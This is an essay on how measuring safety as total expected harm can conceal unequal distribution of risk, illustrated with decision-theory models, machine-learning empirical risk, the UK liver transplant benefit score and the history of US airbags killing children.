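# Who bears the risk when AI safety is measured as total harm

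## What engineers mean by safety

Engineers usually consider a system safer when they expect it to cause less total harm across everyone it affects. Two designs with the same total can distribute risk very differently, so choosing a design by its total also determines who will bear the remaining harm. Suppose two chemical plants are each expected to cause one death per decade among ten thousand neighbours. Every neighbour of the first plant faces the same small risk, while almost all the risk from the second falls on forty households downwind.

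A safety total is a figure such as deaths per year or unsafe answers per thousand. The terms engineers use to define it help show what it includes and what it leaves out.

### Harm and hazard

Under the definition used here, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effect on people exceeds some threshold of severity. A streaming service that picks the wrong compression level for a few seconds of video has made a mistake, but nobody would call it unsafe. A wrong medical diagnosis is well above the threshold. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, uses cases like these to separate applications where safety matters from those where ordinary accuracy is enough.

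Tolerance for harm also varies between technologies in a fairly unprincipled way. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

There is some disagreement about which outcomes belong on the list at all. Safety engineers traditionally counted physical injury, then damage to property, and more recently psychological and environmental damage. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that some writers on AI now add discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. (Whether the word "safety" should stretch that far is a dispute for later.)

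A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. In Habli's example, a driving system misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is the hazard, and the harm would be the car hitting someone. Whether that happens depends on the car's speed, its brakes and whether anybody is crossing. Engineers can therefore remove the hazard or try to keep it from causing harm. In a process that uses flammable materials, they can switch to materials that don't burn, or they can keep the flammable ones and install fire-extinguishing equipment. They generally prefer to switch, because something nobody thought of can always trigger a hazard that still exists.

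### Risk as an expected value

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five technical meanings of "risk" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). The word can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of one (smoking), the event's probability, or its statistical expectation value. Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities.

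Professional risk analysts mostly mean the expectation value, and that is the sense used from here on. To get it, an analyst lists the harmful outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its cost, and adds up the products:

$$\text{risk} = p_1c_1 + p_2c_2 + \dots + p_nc_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ is its cost. If cost means number of deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths. People have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but risk analysts only began calling them "risk" with a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The EU's AI Act, as Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) quote it, similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them.

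There is a good practical argument for this measure. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Road accidents are so numerous that chance evens out, so if the estimates are right, about 100 more people will actually die each year under the optional rule. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives this example and accepts the reasoning for large groups of similar decisions. The argument is much weaker for a single rare or unique event, because there may never be enough similar cases for chance to even out.

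Hansson's other example is a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. Or they can vent the gas outside, which exposes each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.001 probability of death. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths for the first option and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 for the second, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse this option as unfair to the repairman, though he doesn't claim that it is the wrong answer. The calculation can't account for that objection, because it adds harms to different people as if one person carried them all.

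### Uncertainty, and the general definition of safety

All of this presupposes that someone has the probabilities. At a roulette table they do; in most engineering they have some of them. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that remains: a lack of knowledge that people could in principle remedy, though it may be impractical to do so. A designer may have decent failure rates for a valve and no idea how drivers will behave once a car has better brakes. (Some of them drive faster.)

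Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, money that could save far more lives elsewhere. These figures favor sailing without lifeboats, but a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is mistaken. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, since the calculations may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous.

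Much ordinary engineering practice makes more sense in this light. Builders who design a bridge to take twice its maximum expected load are guarding partly against things they can estimate, like variation in the strength of steel, and partly against errors in their own theory. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 such principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories:

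- inherently safe design, such as keeping hydrogen out of an airship
- safety reserves, such as the bridge's extra strength
- safe fail, as with a switch that stops the train if the driver collapses
- procedural safeguards, which include training, audits and posted warnings

Some researchers argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty explains important features of engineers' safety methods. Later authors drew from this work a general definition of safety as reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events.

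Some decision theorists don't accept the two-part definition because they hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would make the second part a case of the first. Hansson replies that people with limited minds can't hold all their beliefs as probabilities, and that in practice they treat a great deal as settled until something goes wrong. We don't need to resolve this dispute to see that a figure for expected deaths covers the risk part of safety and leaves out any uncertainty the analysts could not turn into a probability.

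### Average loss in machine learning

Varshney brought this definition into machine learning in 2016, when he knew of no earlier work that had analysed the field with precise decision-theoretic definitions of safety. His paper with Homa Alemzadeh the same year extended the treatment to surgical robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems. Both papers start from the quantity that most machine learning tries to minimise, the empirical risk:

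$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The model $h$ is a function that turns the features of a case into a prediction. The sample has $m$ cases. For case $i$, $x_i$ is the set of features (a patient's scan, say), $y_i$ is the true answer, and $h(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. The loss function $L$ scores how bad it is to predict $h(x_i)$ when the truth is $y_i$. The empirical risk $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss, which the fraction computes by adding up the losses over all the cases and dividing by $m$.

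If a model checks 1,000 scans for tumours and misses 20, with a loss of 1 for each missed tumour and 0 otherwise, its empirical risk (the average loss) is 0.02. It would still be 0.02 if the model had missed the tumours of any other 20 patients instead.

The average loss over a sample estimates the expected loss over all the cases the model could encounter, and the two converge as the sample grows. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why this is not enough for safety. The sample may come from a different population than the one the model will serve. Even a sample from the right population may contain very few cases of some rare kind, so the model's behaviour on them depends on its built-in assumptions. And a hospital that uses a model on a handful of patients can do much worse than the long-run average. Varshney writes that the maximum error matters more than the average error in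 that situation.

$L$ usually measures an abstract distance between prediction and truth, such as the squared difference, which has no particular connection to loss of life or quality of life. Someone has to add the harm to people, and according to the 2016 papers, the result depends on whose perspective enters the objective. In Varshney's example of a loan, the applicant wants approval whatever the features show about ability to repay, the lender wants to approve only people likely to repay, and society wants a system that doesn't discriminate against protected groups. Only the lender's view matches the typical loss function.

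The researchers who formally defined safety for machine learning recognized early on that measuring safety by average loss favors some people over others. They also proposed limiting the ratio of risks between groups, which belongs in the discussion of remedies.

### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) brings people back into the analysis by first sorting everyone concerned with a risk into three roles: the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person can hold several roles. A climber who sets out alone on a dangerous route for pleasure holds all three. The next steps are to look for ethically troubling combinations of roles, then weigh the risks and benefits for each individual and examine how they are distributed.

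His earlier example of a polluting factory in Sweden shows what the questions add. The economic gains to the Swedish population outweigh the total health risk, so a standard risk-benefit analysis approves the factory. But the neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the gains. The analysis is correct about the totals, but a neighbour could accept every number in it and still object to how the risk and gains are distributed.

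Douglas and colleagues apply the roles to AI. The developer of a robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, makes decisions that affect the passengers, as well as pedestrians and other road users who never ordered a ride. These bystanders depend on choices they have no say in, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this dependence puts them at risk of domination by whoever makes those choices, even if no accident ever happens.

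Habli's definition of AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" raises a similar question. He asks to whom the risk must be acceptable, and in light of what other considerations. He answers that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. This demands more than minimising risk and uncertainty, since a design could do very well on both and still leave one group with a risk it had good reason to reject.

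### What people mean by "AI safety"

Habli writes as a safety engineer, but many people use "AI safety" to mean something else. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions. The broadest, the Safety Conception, covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to large-scale disasters from future systems, up to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and defines it by its methods.

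The word "safety" has probably come to refer more to catastrophe, at least in public argument. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) say in *AI Safety for Everyone* that recent discussion has narrowed to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. But when they reviewed 383 research papers, they found mostly concrete engineering problems, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing about catastrophe appears. The review is therefore good evidence that the engineering tradition is large, but weaker evidence about its share of the whole field.

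The Engineering Conception is the most relevant to the question of who bears risk. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, engineers first identify hazards, the cases in which deploying a system leads to unwanted outcomes. They then estimate how likely each hazard is and recommend ways to reduce the aggregate risk from deployment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this definition of the field excludes useful work that doesn't look like engineering, such as philosophical arguments about the goals of advanced systems or proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They prefer the Safety Conception for that reason.

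Their objection is about which research is included. The word "aggregate" raises a different problem, because a team can follow all of these steps correctly without asking how the risk is distributed among the people exposed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risk-benefit analysis, the distribution of risks and benefits can be analyzed quantitatively, but analysts who add everything up often leave it out.

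## What a single total leaves undecided

Any safety total is a weighted sum of the risks that different groups bear. For a population made up of $G$ groups,

$$R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_Gr_G$$

Here $R$ is the average risk per person, $r_g$ is the average risk in group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the population. The shares add up to 1. Multiplying $R$ by the number of people gives the expected number of victims.

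A group therefore influences $R$ in proportion to its size. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, raising its members' risk by 10 per 100,000 raises $R$ by only 1 per 100,000. This is because every person has the same weight in the sum, which is the main attraction of totals.

Suppose group A has 900,000 people, group B has 100,000, and engineers can choose between two designs:

| | Harm in group A | Harm in group B | Total |
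|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 10 per 100,000 (90 people) | 10 per 100,000 (10 people) | 100 people |
| Design 2 | 6 per 100,000 (54 people) | 36 per 100,000 (36 people) | 90 people |

Design 2 harms ten fewer people in total, with 36 fewer victims in group A and 26 more in group B. It multiplies the risk in B by 3.6, so that a member of B becomes six times as likely to suffer harm as a member of A. Someone might well decide that this trade-off is worth it, but an engineer who reads only the last column accepts it without noticing.

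Design 2 could be a good deal worse for B and still come out ahead. Its lower risk in A spares 36 people, so B's risk could rise by anything less than 36 per 100,000, to just under 46, before the advantage disappeared. In general the total improves whenever

$$\text{rise in } r_B < \frac{w_A}{w_B} \times \text{fall in } r_A$$

The ratio $w_A/w_B$ is 9 in this example. If B were 1% of the population it would be 99. (An objective that protects the worst-off group would favour design 1, at the price of ten more victims.)

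Publishing the figures by group helps only if somebody picks the right groups. If the million people lived in ten regions, each with the same nine-to-one mix of A and B, a regional breakdown would show the risk falling from 10 to 9 per 100,000 in every region. Design 2 would then look like an improvement for everybody.

*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes a similar choice about flood defences. A city can build a levee that makes one neighbourhood completely safe, or a longer system that lowers the risk everywhere without removing it.

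### Equal risks and large death tolls

A planner who wants to keep a single figure but also favor equal risks could try dropping the assumption that every extra death is exactly as bad as the one before. The planner assigns each possible death toll $k$ a utility $u(k)$, a number for how good or bad that outcome is, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. In *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) showed what form this utility function must take to favor equal risks, and that form has some awkward properties.

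Two people are enough to see why. Suppose they face independent risks of death $p$ and $q$. The probability that nobody dies is $(1-p)(1-q)$, the probability that exactly one person dies is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and the probability that both die is $pq$. Multiplying each probability by the utility of its outcome and collecting terms gives

$$E[u] = u(0) + (p+q)\,(u(1)-u(0)) + pq\,(u(0)-2u(1)+u(2))$$

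The sum $p+q$ is the expected number of deaths. If the planner holds it fixed, the first two terms can't change, and the only thing left to vary is the product $pq$. For a fixed sum, this product is largest when the two risks are equal, because

$$pq = \frac{(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2}{4}$$

So the planner prefers equal risks only if the bracket that multiplies $pq$ is positive, which means

$$u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)$$

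Suppose the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If one person bears the whole risk, there is a 0.8 probability that nobody dies and a 0.2 probability that one person does. If two people each independently bear a risk of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.81 for no deaths, 0.18 for one and 0.01 for two. Sharing the risk makes a single death less likely, but makes no deaths and two deaths each slightly more likely. A planner will prefer sharing the risk only if they prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. Decision theorists call this attitude "risk prone".

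A planner who only minimises expected deaths has $u(k) = -k$. The bracket is then $0 + 2 - 2 = 0$, so the planner is indifferent between sharing the risk and putting it all on one person. This is Keeney's point that neither expected fatalities nor average risk per person promotes equity.

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many separate deaths over an equal expected number in one event. With two people, it means preferring one certain death to the coin toss between none and two, so $2u(1) > u(0) + u(2)$. That is the same inequality turned round. Nobody can satisfy both, and a planner who wants to share risks equally and also to avoid disasters has to give up one of the two aims, at least in this model. (Keeney himself argued in 1980 that society should prefer to avoid catastrophes, as Gajdos and colleagues report.)

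The condition for equity also requires the second death to count for less than the first, since it can be rearranged as $u(0) - u(1) > u(1) - u(2)$. Hardly anyone who objects to concentrating a risk on one person believes that. They object because the arrangement is unfair to that person. But $u$ depends only on how many people die, so it can be made to reward fairness only by changing how bad it is for several people to die.

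### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The derivation also relied on the two risks being independent. When a single event threatens many people at once, the conflict can disappear, and it can become impossible to express a concern for equity through the death toll.

Gajdos and colleagues illustrate this with a country of 100 people who live in two cities of 50. A hurricane may strike, and is equally likely to head for either city, where it would kill everybody. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on either city or divide it between them. Suppose the probability of a hurricane is 0.2. If the government protects city A completely, its residents face no risk and each resident of city B faces a risk of 0.1. If it divides the money, everyone faces a risk of 0.05. Under every option, there is a 0.1 probability that 50 people die and a 0.9 probability that nobody does, so expected deaths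 are 5. Because the whole distribution of death tolls is the same, every possible $u(k)$ ranks the options as equal, even though dividing the budget is plainly the fairest.

Dividing the budget is fairer because everyone has the same chance of survival beforehand, which economists call *ex ante* equity. It does not improve *ex post* equity, which is fairness in who actually suffers the harm. If the hurricane gets through, one city is destroyed and the other is untouched.

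Another of their examples keeps the chances equal and changes the outcomes. Four passengers are on a sinking boat whose lifeboat has room for two. If they are chosen by lot, two live and two die. If all four climb in, there is a 0.5 probability that the overloaded lifeboat sinks and kills everyone. Either way, each passenger has a 0.5 risk of death and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who thinks it fairer for everyone to share the same fate will want all four to climb in, while someone averse to catastrophe will prefer drawing lots. Someone who cares only about expected deaths has no reason to prefer either option.

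It matters which kind of equity a planner has in mind. Aiming for equal outcomes favours options in which everyone lives or dies together, which a catastrophe-averse planner tries to avoid. Equalising chances doesn't have to have this effect. If the skipper allots the two seats by lottery, everyone has the same chance of getting one, and two people die, as they would if he gave the seats to his friends.

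*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a later paper by Keeney and Winkler (1985), puts both kinds of equity into one utility model alongside the number of deaths, so fairness no longer has to be represented indirectly through $u(k)$. The model doesn't settle how many lives equality of chances is worth, and is best understood as a way to work out what different answers would imply.

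A planner who knows everyone's individual risk and the probability of every death toll may still lack relevant information. Gajdos and colleagues describe two ways of evacuating five people from another boat that match in both respects. The evacuations differ in who might die alone and who might die with others, and the economists think people care about this. They also note that most of this literature treats people as interchangeable apart from their exposure to risk. That assumption fails when people belong to families or neighbourhoods and society would rather spread a risk across several of these groups than concentrate it in a few.

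*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) provides some early survey evidence on which of these preferences people have. Respondents were given Keeney's dilemma, a choice between two risks to a population of $N$ people. In one, exactly one person, not yet identified, was certain to die. In the other, each person faced an independent $1/N$ risk of death. Expected deaths are one in both cases. With 1,000 people, the independent risks give about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of exactly one death and a 26% chance of two or more. On Keeney's analysis, someone who favours equity should choose the independent risks and someone averse to catastrophe should choose the certain death. A majority of respondents showed catastrophe aversion.

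This result is weaker evidence against equity than it looks. If the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is $1/N$ under both prospects, so respondents weren't choosing between equal and unequal chances. They could have answered as they did and still objected strongly to a policy that put all the risk on one named person. But the result does suggest that most of them would reject the kind of utility function that Keeney's equity condition requires.

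Catastrophe aversion can also mean more than one thing. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to 1,000 people:

- each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, as with heart disease
- there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk, as with a chemical that may or may not cause cancer
- there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die together

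In every case, each person's risk is 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is one. People may dislike the possibility of mass death because so many would die, or because a single chance event decides everyone's fate and no individual can control it. The majority in the 1982 survey preferred the certain death of a randomly chosen person to risks that each person runs separately, so I would be surprised if a desire for individual control explains their answers. An aversion to large numbers of deaths fits their answers better.

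There is a serious moral case against giving any extra weight to catastrophe. Linnerooth-Bayer quotes the view of Lichtenstein and colleagues that public decision-makers ought to save as many lives as possible. A planner who spends more to prevent deaths in one disaster than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths values some people's lives more merely because those people would die together. Linnerooth-Bayer calls the aim of saving the most lives laudable, but she shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which starts from what people want, supports it only if people care mainly about their odds of survival.

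### What to count: the UK liver score

We have so far taken for granted what the total counts, whether victims or deaths. Somebody has to choose that too, and the choice can unintentionally shift risk from one group to another. The UK's system for allocating donated livers is a well-documented case.

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for allocating donor livers. Regional systems had previously given priority to the patients with the most severe disease. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new scheme aimed to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes how planners first used a simulation to compare allocation by need, by utility and by benefit, meaning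 the net years of life gained. They chose allocation by benefit because, in the simulation, it reduced waiting-list deaths and produced the most life-years across the population.

When a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor whose heart is still beating, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult on the main list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the liver is offered to the next patient on the list. Roughly a tenth of these livers go to a separate list for "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching. When a donor's heart has stopped, transplant centres choose which of their own patients will receive the liver.

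In principle the score is the time a patient would live with this liver minus the time the patient would live without it. In practice the designers stopped the clock at five years:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected survival with the liver, up to 5 years} - \text{expected survival without it, up to 5 years}$$

The score counts survival only up to five years after a transplant because its designers lacked data for longer periods. If a 30-year-old would live another 35 years and a 65-year-old would live another 12, the score credits both of them with five.

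In modelling based on patients of the Scottish transplant unit, patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease on the standard UK measure. With a transplant, their median predicted survival was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger, out of a possible 1,826. Without one, it was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. The median score was therefore 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

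In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why the algorithm's score ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years within the five-year window. Expected survival after a transplant is half of the calculation, but it barely distinguishes between patients. The scheme therefore allocates livers more or less by need, although its planners had chosen to allocate them by benefit.

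A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the five-year cap would understate the years of life younger patients stood to gain, and that a long wait could damage their prospects of a career and a family. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't realise how large the effect would be. They also think public discussion of an algorithm's fairness tends to focus on its inputs, such as age or sex, when the quantity it predicts often matters more.

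A longer horizon would also favour some patients over others. Counting every future year of life would shift livers from people in their sixties towards people in their thirties, and some of the older patients would die within months as a result. Adjusting the years for quality of life, as some health systems do, can put disabled people at a disadvantage. Maximising any of these totals would be reasonable, but different people would lose out under each.

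### Who lost priority, and what has changed

Cancer patients lost priority for a different reason. The developers had used separate statistical models for patients with and without liver cancer because the data came from different sources. As a result, a patient with cancer was predicted to survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and so received a lower score. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues raised the problem in *The Lancet* in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). For the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues relays a published defence that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer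 returns. That may justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts longer survival without a transplant for the same patient if they have cancer.

TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures showing that, before the new scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme, the gap grew to more than 200 days.

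In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had found out by accident that the score existed. She learned that no doctor could override it and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was incorrect. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 had received liver-only transplants by other routes. These figures refute the claim that younger patients could never reach the top. They do not show whether a younger patient has to be sicker than an older one to get there, because they include no comparison with equally ill older patients.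 On that question, seven patient charities quoted published research in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which found that some older patients below the minimum criteria for a transplant had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease.

The same charities accept that fewer people have died waiting. The official figures are more mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and allocation moved from regional to national at the same time as the score changed, so it is difficult to know how much of any improvement came from the score. The scheme did at first reduce short-term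 deaths on the list and even out the death rate across age groups, which improved ex post equity, but younger patients waited longer as a result.

Those waits involve harms that a survival score leaves out. One patient in the charities' response, who had a transplant at 39, waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned to end their life if things got worse. The charities asked the health service to consider patients' quality of life while they wait, which would raise the priority of people who are suffering badly but aren't about to die.

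The health service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, after the problem with cancer patients emerged. In May 2023 it stopped using one factor, whether a patient was already in hospital, in the models for patients without cancer. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025) describes further changes recommended in a formal review's September 2025 draft. These included a score based on need, an appeals process, a calculator that would let people check their own scores, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. The charity, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties, welcomed the proposals but complained that adjustments already agreed had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

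The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter in *The Lancet*.

The same organisation has since changed its rules for hearts. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults, partly because they ranked behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that from the following week children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

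## Airbags: lives saved in total, children killed

The people who designed the liver score may not have realised how badly younger patients would do under it. American officials had more warning about airbags. In a 1984 analysis, the government noted that an inflating airbag could injure a child who was too close to it, but concluded that airbags were still well worth having. By November 1996, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people in the United States and killed at least 52, of whom 32 were children.

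### Built to stop an unbelted man

In 1984 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in front-seat protection that worked without the occupant's help, such as airbags or automatic belts. Only 12.5% of occupants wore seat belts at the time, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a January 1997 proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats of new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade.

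To comply, a car had to be able to crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, with a dummy in each front seat, and keep the measurements from the dummies' heads and chests within set limits. It had to pass with the dummies both belted and unbelted. All the dummies were the same size, the "50th percentile male", or average man. This was the test's reference person, the body that a safety test uses to represent everyone.

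The unbelted test largely determined how forceful the airbags had to be. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane 2006) describes what happens in such a crash. The front bumper stops at once, but for about 50 milliseconds the cabin keeps moving and the people inside stay in their seats. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin stops too, and anyone without a belt keeps moving forward at close to 30 miles per hour. The airbag has to be full before then. It also has to absorb the energy a belt would have absorbed, so it needs enough pressure to keep a heavy man from pushing through it to the steering wheel. Small cars stop more abruptly than large ones, so their airbags had to inflate faster.

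An airbag does little harm to a person who meets it once it is full. The danger is in the first two or three inches of its path. An infant in a rear-facing seat in the front is always close to the dashboard. An unbelted child slides forward when the driver brakes, because children are light and most can't brace their feet against the floor. Short drivers often sit close to the wheel to reach the pedals, and anybody can be leaning forward to adjust the radio when the bag inflates.

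Airbags had to be powerful in a severe crash to pass the test, but the standard didn't require them to be just as powerful in a minor one. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), the final rule that followed the January proposal, points out that manufacturers were free to fit inflators with two levels of force, or devices that switched the airbag off when someone was too close. Several manufacturers had reported good results with variable inflation in the 1970s, but the airbags they sold inflated at the same speed in every crash.

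The 1984 analysis had listed two-level inflators among the possible solutions. It compared the airbag to a drug that could save many lives but had side effects for some people, in this case children who were out of position. It said new child-seat laws should make such cases rarer, and called for designers to reduce the risk as far as they could. It concluded that airbags' "overall safety benefits far outweigh this chance occurrence". "Chance" is an odd word here, since the analysis had identified the people most likely to be hurt.

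Kahane reports that studies from the 1970s and 1980s led officials to expect far more benefit than harm for almost every kind of occupant except infants, so they weren't knowingly sacrificing children as a group. They were right about adults but badly wrong about most children.

### Who was saved and who was killed

NHTSA's January 1997 proposal gives the count up to November 1996, and a projection of what would happen each year once every car and light truck on the road had two airbags:

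| | Saved by November 1996 | Killed by November 1996 | Saved per year, full fleet | Killed per year, full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,500 | 19 | 2,327 | 25 |
| Front passengers | 164 | 33 | 714 | 128 |
| Total | 1,664 | 52 | 3,041 | 153 |

Overall, airbags had saved 32 people for every one they killed. The ratio was about 79 to one for drivers but only five to one for passengers. In the projection, all 714 passengers saved were aged 13 or over, and all 128 killed were 12 or under. The projection assumed that airbag design and the way children travelled would not change, and NHTSA hoped to prevent many of these deaths.

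Child deaths also rose quickly as passenger airbags became more common. Airbags killed one child in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 18 in the first eleven months of 1996. Nine of the 32 children were infants in rear-facing seats, and 18 of the others wore no restraint at all. Two wore both a lap and a shoulder belt. The crashes happened at fairly low speeds, and a child could die when everyone else in the car was unhurt. Ten of the 19 drivers were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

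More than two thirds of the people saved in the projection would not be wearing seat belts. Airbags therefore mostly benefited adults and teenagers who could have protected themselves by buckling up, while most of the people they killed were children who depended on someone else to buckle them in or choose their seat.

These counts don't show whether children gained or lost overall, because airbags could have saved some children while killing others. Kahane answered that question with an ingenious comparison. Many models had an airbag only for the driver before they had one for the passenger as well. He took frontal crashes in which a driver and a child were both in the front and at least one of them died. In cars without a passenger airbag, 270 children and 297 drivers died, a ratio of 0.909. In cars with one, 348 children and 261 drivers died, a ratio of 1.333. The drivers had airbags in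 both groups, so he attributed the difference to the passenger airbag:

$$\frac{348/261}{270/297} = \frac{1.333}{0.909} \approx 1.47$$

Children's risk of dying in a frontal crash was 47% higher with an airbag than without one. The effect varied enormously with age:

| Person in the front seat | Change in risk of death in a frontal crash, first airbags compared with none |
|---|---|
| Infant under 1 | +208% |
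| Child aged 1 to 5 | +129% |
| Child aged 6 to 10 | +37% (not statistically significant) |
| Child aged 11 or 12 | −51% |
| Passenger aged 13 or over | −29% |
| Driver | −22% |

Even a separate figure for children would have been misleading, because it would have combined infants, whose risk tripled, with 12-year-olds, whose risk halved. Among children aged 6 to 10, airbags nearly doubled the risk for those not wearing seat belts but made almost no difference for those who were.

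### Trading unbelted adults for children

The quickest remedy was to "depower" airbags by removing some propellant from the inflators. NHTSA's tests suggested that reducing the power of passenger airbags by an average of 20% to 35% would prevent 39 of the 90 deaths it projected each year among forward-facing children. (It also projected 38 infant deaths a year, but had no test results for infants with weaker airbags.) But the same change would also leave between 86 and 280 unbelted passengers a year to die whom full-power airbags would have saved.

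On those figures alone, weaker airbags would lead to between 47 and 241 more deaths a year than they prevented. The agency thought the true balance might be better, because weaker airbags could be gentler on people who wore seat belts. The carmakers' trade association was much more optimistic, predicting that weaker driver and passenger airbags would save 30 to 200 small adults a year and lead to the deaths of at most eight large ones.

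In January 1997, NHTSA wrote that it would favour the children even if the net effect were a loss of life, so its case did not depend on the favourable estimates. It asked the public whether favouring the children would still be right if the loss were large.

The agency's main reason was that a safety device should not kill significant numbers of people in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Seat belts sometimes break ribs while preventing worse injuries, whereas an airbag that kills a child in a minor collision causes a death that the crash would not have. The agency applied this principle to drivers as well as children, so it wasn't simply favoring the young.

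It also gave extra weight to children because they are less able to judge a risk or act on it. The oldest child killed was nine. An unbelted adult could regain most of the lost protection by fastening a belt, which 49 states already required. This distinction is reasonable but rough, because the group that stood to lose protection included 13-year-olds, and it isn't obvious that a young teenager is much more responsible for an unfastened belt than a nine-year-old.

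The final rule in March added another reason. NHTSA feared that if airbags kept killing children, the public would turn against them and many more people would die in the long run. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could accept this reason, but the other two give some deaths more weight than others.

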